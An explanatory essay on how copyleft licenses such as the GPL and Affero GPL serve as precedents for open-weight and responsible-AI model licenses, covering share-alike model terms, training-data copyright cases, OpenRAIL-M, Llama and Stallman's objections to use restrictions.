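# Copyleft and free-software licensing as precedents for open-weights and responsible AI licenses

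## How free-software licenses use copyright to keep programs open

Copyleft is a way of licensing software so that every version people distribute carries the same freedoms as the original. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 1984, devised it for GNU, his project to write a free operating system. The best-known copyleft license is the GNU General Public License, or GPL, which also governs the Linux kernel. Some AI developers have since borrowed from copyleft to release models on terms meant to keep every later version open, and others to attach limits on use that each recipient must pass on to the next. Both groups can cite copyleft as a precedent, though they may mean different parts of it. A license can copy the drafting technique, the legal mechanism that makes it enforceable, or the principle about what users should be free to do, without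 copying the other two.

### The four freedoms and the X Window problem

The "free" in free software refers to freedom, not price. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines a free program as one that users may run for any purpose (freedom 0), study and change (freedom 1), redistribute (freedom 2) and distribute in modified form (freedom 3). Around 1990 the list had only the last three. The project later added the freedom to run the program and numbered it 0 because it was more basic than the others. Because freedom 0 lets any person or organization run a program for their own purposes, Stallman opposes licenses that ban particular uses.

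Freedoms 1 and 3 depend on access to source code, the text that programmers write and edit. The computer runs the executable form, which Stallman's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* describes as "a series of numbers" that is very hard for people to understand or change.

A program can offer all four freedoms without copyleft. Its author can put it in the public domain or use a permissive license, which lets others distribute modified versions on their own terms. Stallman's *The GNU Project* describes how the X Window System, which MIT released as free software under a permissive license, became proprietary for most of its users. Computer companies adapted X to their machines and shipped it inside proprietary Unix systems, in executable form only and under nondisclosure agreements.

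The developers of X had expected this and did not mind, since they wanted many users. Stallman wanted users to have freedom. The companies' changes were small compared with the whole of X but not trivial, and he concluded from them that a license had to cover modified versions too. Otherwise, anyone could withhold the freedoms by making some changes. In the *GNU Manifesto*, he had already announced that everyone could modify and redistribute GNU, but that no distributor could restrict its further redistribution.

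The GNU Project also makes a practical argument for copyleft. Programmers who improve free software often have employers who would rather sell the improved version. According to the project's *What is Copyleft?*, an employer who learns that the law allows distribution only as free software usually releases the work instead of throwing it away. The project credits copyleft with the existence of the GNU C++ compiler. It offers only its own account, without a count of cases, but the incentive is easy to understand.

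### The GPL, clause by clause

Copyright law forbids most copying, adapting and distributing without the owner's permission. An author who uses the GPL keeps the copyright and offers everyone that permission, on conditions. If the author gave up the copyright, nobody would need permission, so the author couldn't impose the conditions that copyleft depends on. The clauses below come from the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007). Stallman and others set up the foundation in 1985 to support GNU.

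Section 2 affirms an unlimited permission to run the unmodified program. People may also make and run modified versions without conditions, as long as they do not pass copies to others and their license remains in force. The license covers the program's output only if the output's content makes it a copy or adaptation of the program.

Section 0 of the GPL defines "modifying" a work as copying from it or adapting it in a way that requires copyright permission, other than by making an exact copy. This ties the license's scope to that of copyright. A programmer who writes new code to do the same job, without copying anything protected, needs no permission and therefore has no obligations under the GPL.

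The GPL's duties begin when someone "conveys" the work, meaning that others can make or receive copies. Letting people use a program over a network without giving them a copy does not count. Under section 5(c), anyone who conveys a modified version must license the entire work, including their own additions, under the GPL to anyone who gets a copy. Separate, independent programs that are only stored on the same disk keep their own licenses.

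**Supplying the source.** Section 1 defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". Section 6 requires anyone who conveys an executable to supply the matching source, including the scripts needed to build and install it. The distributor can provide the source on a disk or a server, or in some cases make a written offer valid for at least three years. For consumer devices that accept modified software from the manufacturer, the distributor must also give the buyer any keys or instructions needed to install a modified version. Without that rule, a manufacturer could publish the source but still prevent customers from using their changes on the device.

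Under section 9 of the GPL, people can receive or run a copy of a program without accepting the license. But only the license gives permission to modify or distribute the program, so anyone who does either has accepted the license or is infringing copyright.

Under section 8, a violation automatically ends the violator's rights. A first-time violator regains them permanently by fixing the problem within 30 days of a copyright holder's notice. A violator who stops also regains them permanently if the holder sends no notice within 60 days. People who received the program from the violator keep their own licenses.

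Recipients can keep their rights because section 10 of the GPLv3 gives each of them a license directly from the original licensors, rather than a sublicense from the last distributor. The same section forbids distributors to add further restrictions, such as a royalty. If another agreement makes it impossible for a distributor to comply with the license, section 12 forbids them to distribute the program at all.

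### What Ben owes

Suppose Ana publishes a program for sorting photographs. Ben adds a feature and uses his version privately, then later sends Cho a copy. Eventually he stops distributing copies and offers a further improved version only as an online service. His duties depend on the license Ana chose.

| Ben's step | Permissive license (MIT) | GPL version 3 | Affero GPL version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
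| Changes the program for private use | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ships his version to Cho | Ana's copyright and permission notices | The whole version under the GPL, its source, and a dated notice of his changes | The same, under the Affero GPL |
| Offers a newer version only as an online service | Nothing | Nothing | An offer of that version's source, at no charge, to everyone who uses it remotely |

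*The MIT License*, as the Open Source Initiative publishes it, requires only that every copy or substantial portion of the program include the copyright and permission notices. Someone who modifies the program can keep the new source code private and forbid recipients to share the additions. The Apache license works similarly, with somewhat longer terms. The Apache Software Foundation tells programmers in its *Frequent Questions about Apache Licensing* that they may distribute modified code under a different license, with acknowledgment, and may keep their changes secret.

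Under the GPL, Ben can charge Cho any price for a copy, and he does not have to send Ana his changes. If he doesn't, she will see them only if Cho or a later recipient shares them, which Ben cannot forbid. Cho's permission to use Ana's code comes from Ana, though the two have never met.

In the last row, the GPL does not require Ben to share his improvements, because his online users never receive a copy and so he never conveys one. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) adds one requirement to close this gap. Under section 13, a modified version must prominently offer its source to everyone who interacts with it over a network. The requirement applies only to modified versions, so Ben would not have to offer the source if he ran Ana's program unchanged.

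The added clause doesn't give Ben's users control either. They can read his source code and run their own copy elsewhere, but he still controls the computing on his server and their photographs. In *Why the Affero GPL*, the GNU Project concedes that it sees no sensible license condition that would solve this, and advises people to refuse to let a service do their own computing for them.

### Conditions and promises

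How Ana can enforce Ben's obligation to supply the source depends on whether it is a condition of her permission or only a promise. If it is a condition, Ben has no permission to distribute the program without the source, and she can sue him for copyright infringement if he does. If it is only a promise, he still has permission and has only broken a contract. The difference matters most for people like Cho, who has signed nothing with Ana, because a contract binds only the parties to it, while copyright binds anyone who copies the program.

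The leading American case on this point concerned model trains. Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project whose software, DecoderPro, let hobbyists program the chips that control model locomotives. Anyone could download it for free under the Artistic License, an open-source license that allowed copying and modification "provided that" users marked their changes and met certain other terms. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing product that included DecoderPro files without the authors' names, the copyright notices or any description of the company's changes.

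The trial court refused Jacobsen a preliminary injunction. It read the license as "intentionally broad" and treated the notice requirements as contract terms, and breaching a contract term creates no presumption of irreparable harm. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit set that decision aside in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in August 2008. Judge Faith Hochberg first noted that the Artistic License described its own terms as conditions, and that "provided that" typically marks a condition under California contract law. Katzer had argued that an author who charges nothing has no economic interest for copyright to protect. Hochberg rejected this, pointing out that open licensing can bring an author market share, reputation and free improvements, and that the notices led users of later copies back to the original project, where they might contribute.

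The ruling carries over to the GPL fairly well, because section 5 also grants permission to convey modified versions "provided that" the distributor meets the listed conditions. But the decision is narrow. It came at the preliminary stage and applied the law of one federal circuit to a different license, and the parties settled in early 2010. Nobody contested that Jacobsen held a copyright or that Katzer's company had copied his work. Without a copyright, a license condition has no permission to limit, so the licensor can rely only on contract.

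Some drafters are drawn to contracts because a contract can impose a much larger range of restrictions than a license that relies on copyright. The GNU Project points out this difference and treats it as a reason for suspicion.

### Striking out added restrictions

Section 10's ban on further restrictions binds the people who receive a program, but not its original author. *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (Bradley Kühn, 2026) describes how companies exploited this gap under version 2 of the GPL. A company would publish its own program "under the GPL, except" that nobody could use it commercially. The exception contradicted the GPL, but users had little choice but to obey it.

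Section 7 of the GPL version 3, which the Affero GPL shares, lists six kinds of term that people may add to material they contribute, including different warranty disclaimers, the preservation of legal notices or author attributions, and a refusal to grant trademark rights. Any other added limit is a "further restriction", which recipients of the program may remove. On this reading, a recipient could delete a ban on military use, for example, so someone who wants limits on use to last has to write a different license.

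A 2026 dispute over the office suite OnlyOffice concerns this clause. Ascensio System released the suite under the Affero GPL with two added terms, which required redistributors to keep the product's logo and gave them no rights to the company's trademarks. Nextcloud and IONOS, two online service companies, built their own version called Euro-Office, removed the trademarks and disregarded the logo requirement. Ascensio objected publicly. Kühn argues that a logo is neither a legal notice nor an author attribution, and that Ascensio's two terms together require people to display a mark they have no right to display.

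The text favors Kühn because section 7's list doesn't mention logos, although Ascensio could reply that a logo attributes the program by telling users who made it. Kühn is not neutral, since he co-wrote the Affero GPL's network clause and has offered to testify for Nextcloud. The dispute had not reached court when he wrote in April 2026.

There is also little case law. The main earlier test involved the database company Neo4j. Kühn, the defendant's expert witness, calls the trial court's decision "highly problematic". The appeal ended in a voluntary dismissal, so no appeals court ruled on the clause in that case. The clause's wording plainly permits removing a restriction, but anyone who does so today runs some risk of a lawsuit.

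### What an AI release contains

The main part of an AI model release is the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The developer usually adds code for running the model and sometimes publishes the training data. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever the license says and whether or not the data is public. Someone in Ben's position can fine-tune such a model, training it further to change its weights, or distill it, training a new model on its outputs without copying its weights. Fine-tuning resembles his edits to Ana's program, while distillation is closer to watching her program run and writing another. The GPL's definition of "modify" covers only acts that need copyright permission, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights at all. Its definition of source code is also hard to apply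 to models, because developers modify a model by training its weights further but would need the data and the training code to rebuild it from scratch.

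## Share-alike terms for AI models and their training data

People use the word copyleft for two different proposals about AI. In one, a developer releases a model's weights on share-alike terms, so anyone who fine-tunes the model and passes it on must keep the new version open. In the other, people who wrote copyleft code and text claim that a model trained on their work must itself be copyleft. Suppose Ana now publishes a model instead of a program. Share-alike weights would bind Ben, who builds on her model, while a claim about training data would bind Ana. A court could accept either and reject the other, because her license depends on whatever rights she has in her weights, and the claim against her depends on the rights of the people whose work she trained on.

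### Keeping fine-tuned versions open

The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0* is a copyleft license that covers models as well as ordinary software. It defines a "model" as weights, biases, parameters, optimizer states (values a training program saves so it can resume) and any other byproduct of training. Many fine-tuners publish only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users load on top of the original model. The definition covers adapters because they are byproducts of training.

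Under the Fair AI license, "modifying" a model includes training it in any way or combining it with another model. The GPL covers only changes that need copyright permission. The Fair AI license can go further because its rules are contractual obligations as well as conditions, and anyone who doesn't agree to them may not use the model at all.

Anyone who shares a copy, changed or unchanged, must also give the recipient the license text and the source. Modified versions must carry the same license or another that grants at least the same permissions. If Ben fine-tunes Ana's model on his customers' photographs and gives the result to Cho, she gets the new weights and may pass them on. Ben doesn't have to share the photographs, because the license's definition of source code includes models but excludes the datasets used to train them.

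The network clause resembles the one in the Affero GPL. If Ben lets people use his modified model online, he must give them a reasonable way to obtain the source, such as a download link. If they interact only with the model, a link to its weights is enough. This clause probably matters more for models than for most programs, since many companies sell access to a model without distributing copies.

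Ben still has at least two ways around these duties. He could distill Ana's model by training his own model on its outputs, since the license claims no rights in them. He would then have neither trained her model further nor combined it with his own. He could also choose the Affero GPL instead, which a clause in the license allows. The Affero GPL defines modifying more narrowly, so if copyright does not protect weights, Ben could argue that his fine-tuning needed no permission and triggered no duty. This option weakens the contractual backup that the drafters had built in.

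### What counts as a model's source

The Fair AI license leaves out datasets, which puts it on one side of a dispute among free-software organizations about what users of a model need. Users can fine-tune the weights to improve a model's Welsh, but they may need to see its training data to learn why it recommends the wrong dose of a drug.

The Free Software Foundation holds that users need a model's training data. In *Free Software Foundation’s criteria for free machine learning applications*, a 2025 talk at the developers' conference FOSDEM, Kooyman and Siewicz said that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. They based this on the freedoms to study and modify, which give people control of their own computing. They called their criteria a work in progress and conceded that the parts of a model that are not software have no equivalent of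 source code.

In October 2024, the foundation said that the scripts for processing the data must also be free. It accepted that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold some data, such as medical records. It would still call the resulting system nonfree, but it thought using one could be excusable for work as important as diagnosing disease. Stallman had tentatively concluded in August 2023 that weights should carry a free license, whether they were more like data or like executable code, because they help control how a system behaves.

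The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition 1.0, also from October 2024, requires less. Developers must release the weights and the code used to train and run the system, but for the data they need only provide enough information that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". They must say where to get any public datasets and describe the ones they cannot share.

The initiative's main reason is legal. A developer may be allowed to train on a book or a hospital record but not to publish it, and the rules differ between countries. If the definition required all the data, few large models could meet it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) likewise notes that copyright, privacy and producers' rights complicate claims that a training corpus is open.

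The foundation's standard follows more directly from the four freedoms. More developers can meet the initiative's standard, but outsiders will struggle to check it, since few can afford to train a large model to see whether it is "substantially equivalent". Full access to the data would not make that training cheaper, but it would let people search the data for errors, private information or their own work.

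The disagreement matters in practice when someone puts the GPL on a model. Suppose Ana releases her model's weights under the GPL but not the training data, and Cho wants to give a copy to a friend. Cho must supply the source, which the GPL defines as the preferred form for making modifications. She has the weights, but if the source includes the training data, she can't supply it and so has no permission to share the model. Ana can still distribute the model because she needs no license for her own work. A court would probably avoid an interpretation under which recipients could never use the permission the license gives them, but Cho can't be sure of that. Ana could remove the risk by stating what counts as source, as the Fair AI license does.

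### When training needs permission

The claim that copyleft data produces a copyleft model has three premises:

- Training on a work requires the copyright owner's permission.
- The trained model contains the work or derives from it.
- Whoever distributes the model therefore distributes a version of the work and must meet the license's conditions.

If all three hold, the consequences could be severe. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) warns that a strong copyleft license might extend to the model, the training code and any new data, even where the license on some of that data forbids publication. Copyleft licenses can also conflict with each other. For example, the Linux kernel is available only under version 2 of the GPL, which is incompatible with version 3. If the argument were accepted in full, nobody could distribute a model trained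 on both the kernel and programs under version 3.

A share-alike condition on training assumes that AI companies need permission to train on the work, and that premise is weak in the United States. Fair use lets people copy protected work for some purposes without asking, and the GPL itself acknowledges that right. *Anthropic Settles Copyright Suit* (Mireles, 2025) quotes Judge William Alsup's order in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which held that "the training use was a fair use". If that is correct, an AI company doesn't need the license to train on the work and can ignore the share-alike condition.

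Copyleft authors have some arguments against fair use under American law. The developer also won in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court treated market harm as the most important factor and found that the plaintiffs had not proved any. Authors who give their software away would have trouble showing lost sales. They could cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, which recognized reputation and free improvements as economic interests, although that case did not concern fair use.

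European Union law permits copying lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for respecting these reservations. For works online, a reservation must be machine-readable. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it is unsettled what qualifies beyond robots.txt, the file that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid. A programmer who only attaches the GPL to code may therefore not have reserved the right.

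European judges also disagree on whether the exception covers training. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that it covers copying works to assemble a training dataset but not training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, addressed the question when advising the EU's Court of Justice on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He considers that training involves reproducing works, but finds that exempting those copies would not unreasonably prejudice the works' owners, which points toward the exception covering them. He advises the court not to decide the question in this case and calls some of his views provisional.

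### Whether a model contains its training data

The Munich case also tested the premise that a model contains the works it was trained on. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* describes how users could obtain the lyrics with prompts as simple as asking for the text of a named song. The court thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the model to have reproduced them by coincidence. It concluded that they were fixed in the weights and did not require GEMA to identify where in the weights they were.

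Kangxin's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the Munich court stretched the meaning of reproduction and undermined the mining exception by treating the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as a copy. But the law already treats stored forms that look nothing like the original work, such as compressed files, as copies. The objection is stronger when a user has to supply much of the text or try many times to get the rest, but neither was necessary in the Munich case.

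OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Meanwhile, the same court ruled against the music generator Suno over six songs. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing the songs as parameters in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany. The court also applied American law to Suno's training in the United States and rejected its fair use defense.

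The High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* in November 2025, holding that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. However, William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty never claimed that the model stored the photographs. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making its weights would have infringed copyright. The judge held that exposing the weights to copies during training was not enough to make the model an infringing copy. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 (Tobitt, 2025) and took its argument to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

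The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because only the Munich court had evidence that the model could reproduce the works. Both rulings fit the test that Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to adopt. Under that test, a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work in a straightforward way. They call this likely outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI developers in several copyright cases, but had no such clients by July 2026.

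Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023) wrote in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that a model is "most likely a derivative work" of its training data. This broader theory would help copyleft authors more, because a share-alike condition could then apply even to a model that reproduces nothing word for word. Neither the Munich court nor the London court adopted it.

The forum post *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model* presents a transformer with 5 million parameters that memorizes and emits the source code of Linux 1.0, from 1994. A programmer built it to show what is at stake for copyleft, and released the weights under the permissive MIT license even though the kernel is under the GPL. The release complied with a draft of the Open Source AI Definition, which the programmer criticizes for ignoring the legal status of training data. The programmer also asks why the model wouldn't remain under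 the GPL if a compressed archive of the kernel does.

It would under the extraction test, but the programmer designed the model to memorize one program, so the example tells us little about how much copyleft code a large model contains. The post also cites a 2022 finding by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that language models more readily reproduce passages that appear many times in their training data. Developers whose programs are widely copied would therefore have a better claim than developers whose programs are obscure, and each would have to show that the model reproduces their own code.

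### What a copyleft author could win

Even if a model has memorized GPL code, the GPL requires a company to provide source code only when it distributes a copy. A company that keeps its model on its own servers distributes at most the code that appears in the model's answers, while one that publishes the weights distributes everything in them. Applying the GPL to models because of their training data would therefore create more legal risk for open-weight developers than for companies that keep their weights private. The Affero GPL's source-code requirement might apply to hosted models, but only if a court considered the whole model a modified version of the program.

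Winning a lawsuit would not necessarily force the developer to open the model either. A court can order an infringer to pay damages or stop distributing, as the Munich court ordered Suno to stop. The infringer can then retrain without the work or withdraw the model. The GPL grants permission in return for openness, but an infringer can usually refuse those terms and face the ordinary remedies instead.

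The Free Software Foundation ran into this limit with Anthropic in March 2026. According to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, the company's training data had apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of Stallman that the foundation publishes under its copyleft license for documents. The foundation urged Anthropic to give every user the complete training inputs, the model, its training configuration and the source code. It had not sued. Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* quotes the foundation as saying that if it joined such a lawsuit and found its license violated, it "would certainly request user freedom as compensation".

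Anthropic could agree to that in a settlement, but the foundation has little leverage. Alsup had already ruled that training on books was fair use, and the $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* concerned books downloaded from pirate libraries. Anyone could copy the foundation's book for free, so a claim about downloading it is harder to bring. The demand is better understood as a statement of its principle that users should control the software they rely on.

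### Writing the condition into the data license

Authors could instead write licenses that mention training. *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024) examines this option, mainly for the Creative Commons share-alike licenses, which cover much of the free text and images online. The share-alike condition in those licenses applies to "adapted material", and Szkalej and Senftleben doubt that a trained model qualifies. They also find that where a copyright exception permits training, developers can use the material without accepting any share-alike duty.

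The study presents the Creative Commons community with two options. It can let the exceptions apply, which keeps its works widely usable but leaves share-alike with little effect on AI. Or it can reserve its rights and permit training on the condition that the resulting model is open. It could extend this condition to the model's outputs through a chain of contracts from developer to user. Requiring an open model is workable in Europe, where owners can opt out of the mining exception. In the United States, a developer with a good fair use defense would have no reason to accept the condition. The chain of contracts is weaker still, since a contract does not bind someone outside the chain who obtains the output.

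Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2026) propose a Contextual Copyleft AI license in *The case for contextual copyleft*. It would extend the obligations on open-source code to any generative model trained on that code. They argue that this would give programmers more control, encourage open models and discourage "open-washing", in which a company calls a model open while withholding important parts.

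They also accept that open AI carries a higher risk than ordinary open software, especially of misuse, and they support the license only alongside strong regulation. Regulation is important because the license would apply to a model no matter how dangerous it was. If testing showed that a model could help people make weapons, the developer would have to keep it off the market or open it to everyone. The developer might not be able to open it with limits on use, because, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) observes, the GPL and similar licenses allow no extra restrictions on derived works.

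### Share-alike or permissive release

For a developer choosing a license for a new model, the best argument for share-alike is still the history of the X Window System. If the developer uses a permissive license, a company can fine-tune the model with data that nobody else has and sell access to the result without sharing anything in return. Under the Fair AI license, the company would have to offer its customers the new weights. These weights would be useful even without the data, because people can test them, fine-tune them again or merge them with others.

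The same duty can expose private information. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes Ana's model on patient records and lets patients use it online. The network clause would entitle those patients to the weights, which could reveal any records the model has memorized. To avoid this, the clinic could use the model only internally, train on data without personal details, or choose a model with a permissive license. There may also be no lawful way to merge two models that have different share-alike licenses.

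Share-alike also works only if people want the model enough to accept the terms. The GNU Project applies this reasoning to software libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. It recommends the full GPL for a library that offers something proprietary developers can't easily get elsewhere, and a weaker copyleft license for one that only matches existing alternatives. By that reasoning, Ana should choose share-alike if her model does something that no permissively licensed model can. She would lose most of her leverage once a comparable model appeared under a permissive license.

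## Licenses that pass limits on use downstream: RAIL, OpenRAIL and Llama

A share-alike license would let Ben use Ana's model to screen asylum applicants, as long as he kept his version open. To rule that out, Ana needs a behavioral-use license, which bans the use and requires Ben to pass the ban on. As with copyleft, the terms apply to every later version, but they include a list of forbidden purposes, which conflicts with freedom 0.

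### The OpenRAIL-M license

BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, wrote a license for its language model BLOOM and then adapted it for AI models in general as OpenRAIL-M. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, and M for model. "Open" distinguishes it from stricter licenses in the same family. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* mentions two models, OPT-175 and SEER, whose licenses allowed only research. An OpenRAIL license lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model free of charge, except for uses that the license bans.

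OpenRAIL-M bans 13 uses, in an attachment. Some of the bans repeat existing law, such as those on breaking any law or exploiting minors. Others cover conduct that is legal in many places:

- giving medical advice or interpreting medical results
- generating information for use in law enforcement, the courts, immigration or asylum
- making fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights
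- publishing the model's output without disclosing that a machine generated it
- disparaging people

The other use restrictions cover harmful falsehoods, personal information, impersonation, discrimination and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. The ban on medical advice has no exception for doctors. The RAIL Initiative suggests that people who think their use is harmless ask the licensor for permission.

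OpenRAIL-M defines a derivative more broadly than the GPL does. The definition includes modified versions and any model made by transferring patterns from the original's weights or outputs "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly". Ben could avoid the Fair AI license by distilling Ana's model, but under OpenRAIL-M his distilled model would still be a derivative. OpenRAIL-M might not cover his model if he used her model's outputs to train it for a quite different task. The license also counts offering a model over the internet as distribution, so he can't avoid its terms by keeping the weights on his own server.

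When Ben gives Cho his version, he must write the use limits into their agreement as "an enforceable provision", notify her of them and give her a copy of OpenRAIL-M. He must also mark the files he changed and keep the existing copyright notices. Otherwise he can choose his own terms, so he may charge Cho, forbid her to share his version, or sell online access and never release his weights. OpenRAIL-M is therefore close to a permissive license, except that nobody may remove the use limits. Those limits don't cover the accompanying source code. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* explains that the BLOOM license left the code out because BigScience had obtained it under standard open-source terms.

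Section 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict violators' use "remotely or otherwise", to update the model electronically and to modify its output. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The licensor has no way to reach weights that a user has downloaded and runs on their own computer, so the clause matters mainly for models that stay connected to the licensor. It still reverses the approach of version 3 of the GPL, which makes some device manufacturers hand over their installation keys so that owners control the software.

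The wording also leaves it unclear how Ana could enforce the limits. OpenRAIL-M permits redistribution "provided that" Ben meets the listed requirements. The same phrase helped Jacobsen show that his license imposed conditions. But the list of banned uses begins "You agree not to use", which sounds more like a promise. Ana could argue that the bans are still conditions, because the copyright grant is "subject to the terms and conditions" of the whole license.

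### Llama and Muse

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) combines limits on use with terms that protect Meta's business. It binds anyone who clicks "I Accept" or who uses or distributes any part of the model. Users must follow an acceptable-use policy that Meta keeps on a separate web page, and the agreement doesn't settle whether later changes to that page bind people who already have the model.

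Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids, among other things, using Llama with outside tools designed to generate unlawful content. It also withholds the license for multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union, though they may still use finished products that contain those models.

A company needs a separate license, which Meta may refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4 came out. A company that passes the threshold later keeps its rights. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* used the same threshold.

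Anyone who distributes Llama 4, or a product containing it, must display "Built with Llama" and supply a copy of the agreement with the model. Copies of the model must also carry Meta's attribution notice. If a developer uses Llama or its outputs to train another model and distributes that model, its name must begin with "Llama". The naming rule therefore covers models distilled from Llama's outputs, but the duty to follow the acceptable-use policy covers only the materials Meta released. Developers own their modifications. If a developer breaches any term, Meta may end the license, and the developer must then delete the model. The GPL, by contrast, gives a first-time violator 30 days to fix the problem.

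Meta has since moved to a new family of models, Muse, which it licenses on very different terms. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license (Hugging Face, 2026). In October it released the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes that model's license only as having "limited commercial terms".

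According to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, the Muse license requires products to display "Built with Muse" and users to accept an acceptable-use policy. Companies that make more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate license to deploy the model. Lambert reads these terms as also covering outputs and derivatives, which makes it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on Muse's outputs. He expects many companies to ignore the license and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. He notes that almost no one complied with the equivalent notice for Llama.

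The user and revenue thresholds let Meta bargain with large companies. They do not depend on how anyone uses the model, so an argument for banning harmful uses does not justify them.

Whether a license counts as open source can matter legally in the EU, where the AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some duties. But *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the exemption does not cover frontier models. A more permissive license would therefore not exempt developers of the most capable models from those duties.

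### Who may remove a term

| | GPL version 3 | OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What travels downstream | The GPL itself, covering the whole work | The 13 use limits and a copy of the license | Meta's agreement, which includes its acceptable-use policy |
| Must distributors share source? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it ban any use? | No | Yes | Yes, and very large companies need separate permission |
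| Who may add terms? | Contributors, from a short list of permitted kinds | Anyone, for their own version, if the use limits stay | The agreement doesn't forbid it |

If someone adds a limit on use to a GPL program, recipients may remove it. The Free Software Foundation gave users this right to preserve the program's freedom, according to a statement quoted in Slashdot's *The FSF Condemns Unauthorized Derivatives of GNU Licenses*. Recipients of a model under OpenRAIL-M, by contrast, must keep the license's listed bans and impose them on anyone they pass the model to. The GPL keeps distributors from restricting users by making them pass on terms they might prefer to drop, and OpenRAIL-M uses the same technique to make distributors impose restrictions.

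### Stallman's objections and the replies

Supporters of software freedom object to limits on use even when the banned uses are terrible. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman argues that a license banning torture would not work. Developers can enforce a license only through the state, and a state that tortures people will ignore the license or have the lawsuit dismissed on grounds of national security. He considers a ban on fraud unnecessary because fraud is already a crime.

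The RAIL Initiative argues that the limits deter misuse even when nobody is enforcing them, because a licensor always could. It concedes that their presence alone may not be enough. Deterrence seems hopeless against a government or an anonymous harasser, but more plausible against an insurer that wants to automate its refusals in a country where that is legal, since the insurer has lawyers and could lose money and its reputation.

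Stallman also thinks that limits on use stretch copyright dangerously, and asks whether readers would want books with conditions on how they may use the information in them. OpenRAIL-M and the Llama agreement can partly avoid this objection by asking users to accept a contract. A contract binds only those who agree to it, so the drafters want the limits repeated each time the model is passed on.

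Even if the limits were enforceable, each developer would ban different things, because people disagree about ethics. Stallman, for example, supports medical experiments on animals and some military uses of software. If each of an operating system's hundreds of components had its own list of banned uses, users would have to check every list before each task. Stallman predicts that most users would switch to proprietary systems.

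The problem could also arise with AI models, because OpenRAIL-M lets Ben add restrictions to Ana's and Cho add more. Anyone who merges two models may have to obey both lists. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff and colleagues, 2024) cites this inconsistency as a reason to standardize the clauses and build tools for choosing them. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) examined more than 300 licenses made with a license generator and found that they were converging on common combinations of clauses. Standard clauses would make the lists easier to check, but they would not help someone whose work they prohibit, such as a doctor who wants a second opinion from the model.

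Stallman's most basic objection is that developers should not have the power to limit how people use their programs. He compares a program to a pen, whose maker must not control what people write with it, even if they write horrible things. Developers can still choose which features to build. Slashdot reported that the Free Software Foundation made a related argument in January 2025, objecting that the Llama 3.1 license gives Meta powers that only elected lawmakers should exercise.

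Supporters of use limits reply that the alternative may be no release. A developer who fears what people will do with a model can keep it private, sell access to it or restrict it to researchers, as the licenses for OPT-175 and SEER did. Each option gives the developer more power over users than OpenRAIL-M does. The argument is good when the developer really would hold the model back, but outsiders can rarely tell whether that is the case. Stallman's advice to leave out harmful features is also harder to follow for a general-purpose model, because a model that can draft letters can also draft threatening ones.

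In April 2026, the Free Software Foundation declared RAIL licenses nonfree and unethical. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, it repeated its objection to restricting use and added that the licenses don't require the release of what users need to control their computing, including the complete training inputs and the source code. The foundation would rather address injustice through public support for freedom-respecting tools, strong copyleft and organizations with the resources to enforce it.

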